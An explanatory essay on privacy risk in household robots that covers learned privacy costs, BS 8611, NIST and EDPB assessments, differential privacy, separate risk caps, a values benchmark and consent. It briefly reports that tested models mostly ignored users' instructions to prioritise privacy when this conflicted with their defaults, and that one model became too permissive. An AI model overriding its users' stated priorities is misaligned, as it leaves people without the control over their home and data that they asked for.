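Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed privacy controls suit household robots poorly, because preferences vary between people and situations, and because blurring or hiding data can remove what the robot needs to do its job. They propose that the robot learn each user's limits and choose its behaviour to maximise the average value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[R_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,C_{\text{privacy}}(s_t,I_t,a_t)\right]$$

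Here *R* is the reward for progress on the task and *C* is the privacy cost, which depends on the situation *s*, the action *a* and the robot's inferences *I*. The weight λ is how much the user values privacy over help, and γ discounts later steps. The robot learns the cost and the weight from instructions ("never look at the documents on my desk"), corrections ("that's private") and gestures such as turning the robot away.

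The proposal fits the finding by Sullivan and colleagues that one example from a person helps more than their general attitude. But it comes from a position paper with no experiments, and it has two weaknesses. The robot is corrected only after it has done something wrong, and the formula sets no upper limit on privacy harm, so a large enough task reward can outweigh any breach. In one of Sullivan and colleagues' case studies, Grok 3 became too permissive after it was given a person's relaxed answers about another scene. A manufacturer could reduce both weaknesses by starting with strict rules and letting the robot relax only some of them. For example, a ban on sending bedroom video out of the home could stay in force whatever the robot learns.

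### How assessors rate privacy risk today

Existing methods rate privacy risk by likelihood and severity, as a risk matrix does, but they assess a whole product or use of data rather than individual actions. The British standard BS 8611 covers ethical hazards in robots. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) describes these as broader than physical hazards because they include psychological and social ones. The standard's 2016 edition defined ethical risk as the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely a hazard affects people.

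In *RoboTed* (2020), Winfield and Winkle applied that edition to an imaginary robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a child-minding mode that lets parents watch and listen. They rated each risk high, medium or low, without numbers. Theft of a child's images and voice recordings was a medium risk, and weak security that could let hackers control the toy was a high one. They recommended removing the child-minding mode because parents might come to rely on it. They called the process subjective and advised designers to consult a wide range of users.

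NIST asks how likely a given use of data is to create a problem for a representative group of people, and how serious the impact would be. It describes likelihood as an analysis of context. In a draft, NIST (2015) acknowledged that the impact on individuals is hard to assess by itself and added the impact on the organisation. This may make the assessment easier, but it could also give more weight to harms that embarrass the manufacturer than to harms suffered by people who never complain.

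In Europe, organisations must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before any use of personal data likely to pose a high risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a standard form for these assessments for public consultation in 2026. Its guide to completing the form, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), says that assessors often rate likelihood and severity on scales of two to five levels. Each organisation describes its own method and states what level of risk it accepts.

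None of these sources gives a numerical cutoff. The RoboTed ratings are in words, NIST's risk model has no percentage above which a risk is unacceptable, and the EDPB leaves the acceptance level to the organisation. The EDPB also says that a very severe risk may be unacceptable however unlikely it is, which conflicts with a flat ten percent cutoff.

The European assessment also requires the organisation to show that its use of data is necessary and that it has chosen the least intrusive effective option. A risk gate has no such test. If the robot could find the charger by touch, or ask someone to bring it, filming the bedroom would fail this test even at a 0.1 percent risk.

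### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy does use an exact number, but the number limits how much an output can reveal about one person. Suppose two sets of data, *D* and *D′*, differ only in one person's information. A program satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

$$P(\text{output in } S \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{output in } S \mid D')$$

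For example, a manufacturer might want to know how many homes contain an insulin pen. Each robot reports the truth with 73.1 percent probability and the opposite otherwise. A "yes" is then 0.731 ÷ 0.269 = 2.72 times as likely from a home with a pen as from one without. That ratio is *e*, so ε is 1. If ten percent of homes have a pen, about 31.5 percent of robots report "yes", and the manufacturer can calculate the ten percent from that share.

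Now suppose an observer suspects, with a probability of ten percent, that a particular home has a pen. The odds are 1 to 9, and a "yes" multiplies them by *e*:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times e \approx 0.302, \qquad \frac{0.302}{1+0.302} \approx 23\%$$

No output from a program with ε = 1 can raise the observer's suspicion above 23 percent here, but the chance of harm can be higher. If an insurer rejects everyone it considers more than 20 percent likely to have diabetes, a "yes" always leads to rejection. The guarantee limits how much the person's data can change the chance of rejection, which in this case is 73 percent with a pen and 27 percent without.

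The protection also weakens with each report. If the robot sends a fresh report with ε = 1 every day for a week, the total ε can reach 7, and seven answers of "yes" would raise a suspicion from 10 percent to 99 percent. Differential privacy for a statistic does not protect the person in the bedroom if someone watches the original video. Zhang and colleagues add that the technique can require a lot of computing and make a robot perform worse.

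### Separate caps on safety and privacy

Suppose a robot checks each action separately for safety and privacy, with a ten percent cutoff for each. An action rated nine percent on both passes, but its chance of causing at least one kind of harm can be as high as 18 percent if the two never occur together. A limit on the sum of the two probabilities would prevent this, but it would treat a glimpse of someone undressed as equivalent to a burn. Weighting the two harms requires someone to compare how bad they are, as in the formula that derives a cutoff from harms and benefits.

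Separate caps can also block every option. The table gives hypothetical risks over a year for an older person who lives alone with a robot that can detect falls by camera.

| Option | A fall with no help for hours | An outsider sees intimate footage | Result with two 10% caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera always off | 14% | 0% | Blocked on safety |
| Camera on by day only | 11% | 7% | Blocked on safety |
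| Camera always on | 3% | 12% | Blocked on privacy |

The camera must be either on or off, so the robot cannot avoid choosing. If the two harms are equally bad, leaving the camera off has the lowest expected loss, because leaving it on raises the chance of exposure by 12 percentage points and lowers the chance of an unattended fall by 11. Leaving it on becomes the better choice if exposure is less than about 92 percent (11/12) as bad as an unattended fall. The person who lives there should judge how the two harms compare, and might choose privacy even when a doctor would not. A better sensor could remove the need to choose. Sullivan and colleagues mention earlier work on low-resolution sensors, which might recognise a fall without producing a recognisable picture.

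The RoboTed toy raises a similar conflict. Winfield and Winkle want its cloud service to protect privacy by deleting personal data immediately after use, but they also want a log of what the toy did so that accidents are easier to investigate. As a compromise, they would keep the log inside the toy and save only the last few hours.

Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, studied how models choose when values such as safety and privacy conflict. Their benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 computer-generated household images, each with a description of the situation and several possible actions that favour different values. They tested ten models used in robotics. When free to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and less often chose actions that protected privacy.

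The benchmark has no correct answer for a free choice, and safety may deserve priority in many of the scenes, so the models' choices were not necessarily wrong. In a second test, which did have correct answers, the researchers told each model which value to put first. The models did so 65 to 80 percent of the time when that value matched their usual choice, but only 13 to 25 percent of the time when it conflicted. Choosing at random would have succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, it usually failed to follow the instruction.

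A family that tells its robot to put privacy first may therefore see little change in its behavior, which is a reason to enforce privacy rules outside the planner. However, the tested models had at most about eight billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. Han and colleagues also raised one model's success rate in the conflicting cases from 18 to 78 percent by training it on part of the benchmark, although the test scenes came from the same source as the training scenes.

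### Consent and people who cannot give it

Some people would reject any privacy cutoff and require consent, because whether an event is a wrong at all depends on consent rather than on its probability. If a resident has said that the robot must not film in the bedroom, it isn't entitled to enter with the camera on just because the chance of capturing them undressed is only one percent. A robot that helps a resident bathe is certain to see them naked, but that is no objection if the resident asked for the help.

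This is persuasive for adults who understand what they are agreeing to. But agreeing to a camera for finding chargers doesn't mean agreeing to have diabetes diagnosed from its footage. Consent also takes effort. In 19 interviews about home robots in *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted a robot to ask permission each time it used a child's data. Parents might soon stop reading such frequent requests.

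The main difficulty is that the robot often cannot ask the people it might record for permission. A guest may not know that it has a camera, a toddler cannot understand the question, and someone asleep cannot answer. In an earlier survey described by Bell and colleagues, adults worried particularly about guests and children, who may be less aware of the privacy risks. One resident's agreement doesn't count as another's, especially when one of them controls the robot.

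EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists consent as one of six legal grounds for using personal data under European law. Even sensitive data, such as health information, may be used to protect someone's vital interests if that person is unable to consent. Vulnerable people may also find it hard to agree or object freely, according to the template.

A household robot could follow a similar order. It would obey any refusal it knew about, and keep its camera off in private rooms when it could not ask. The probability estimate would have a smaller role, such as judging whether someone is in the room or whether there is an emergency. The robot would knock at the bedroom door and leave the charger where it was if nobody answered. If it had just heard a heavy fall inside and nobody answered, it would have a reason to go in with the camera on.
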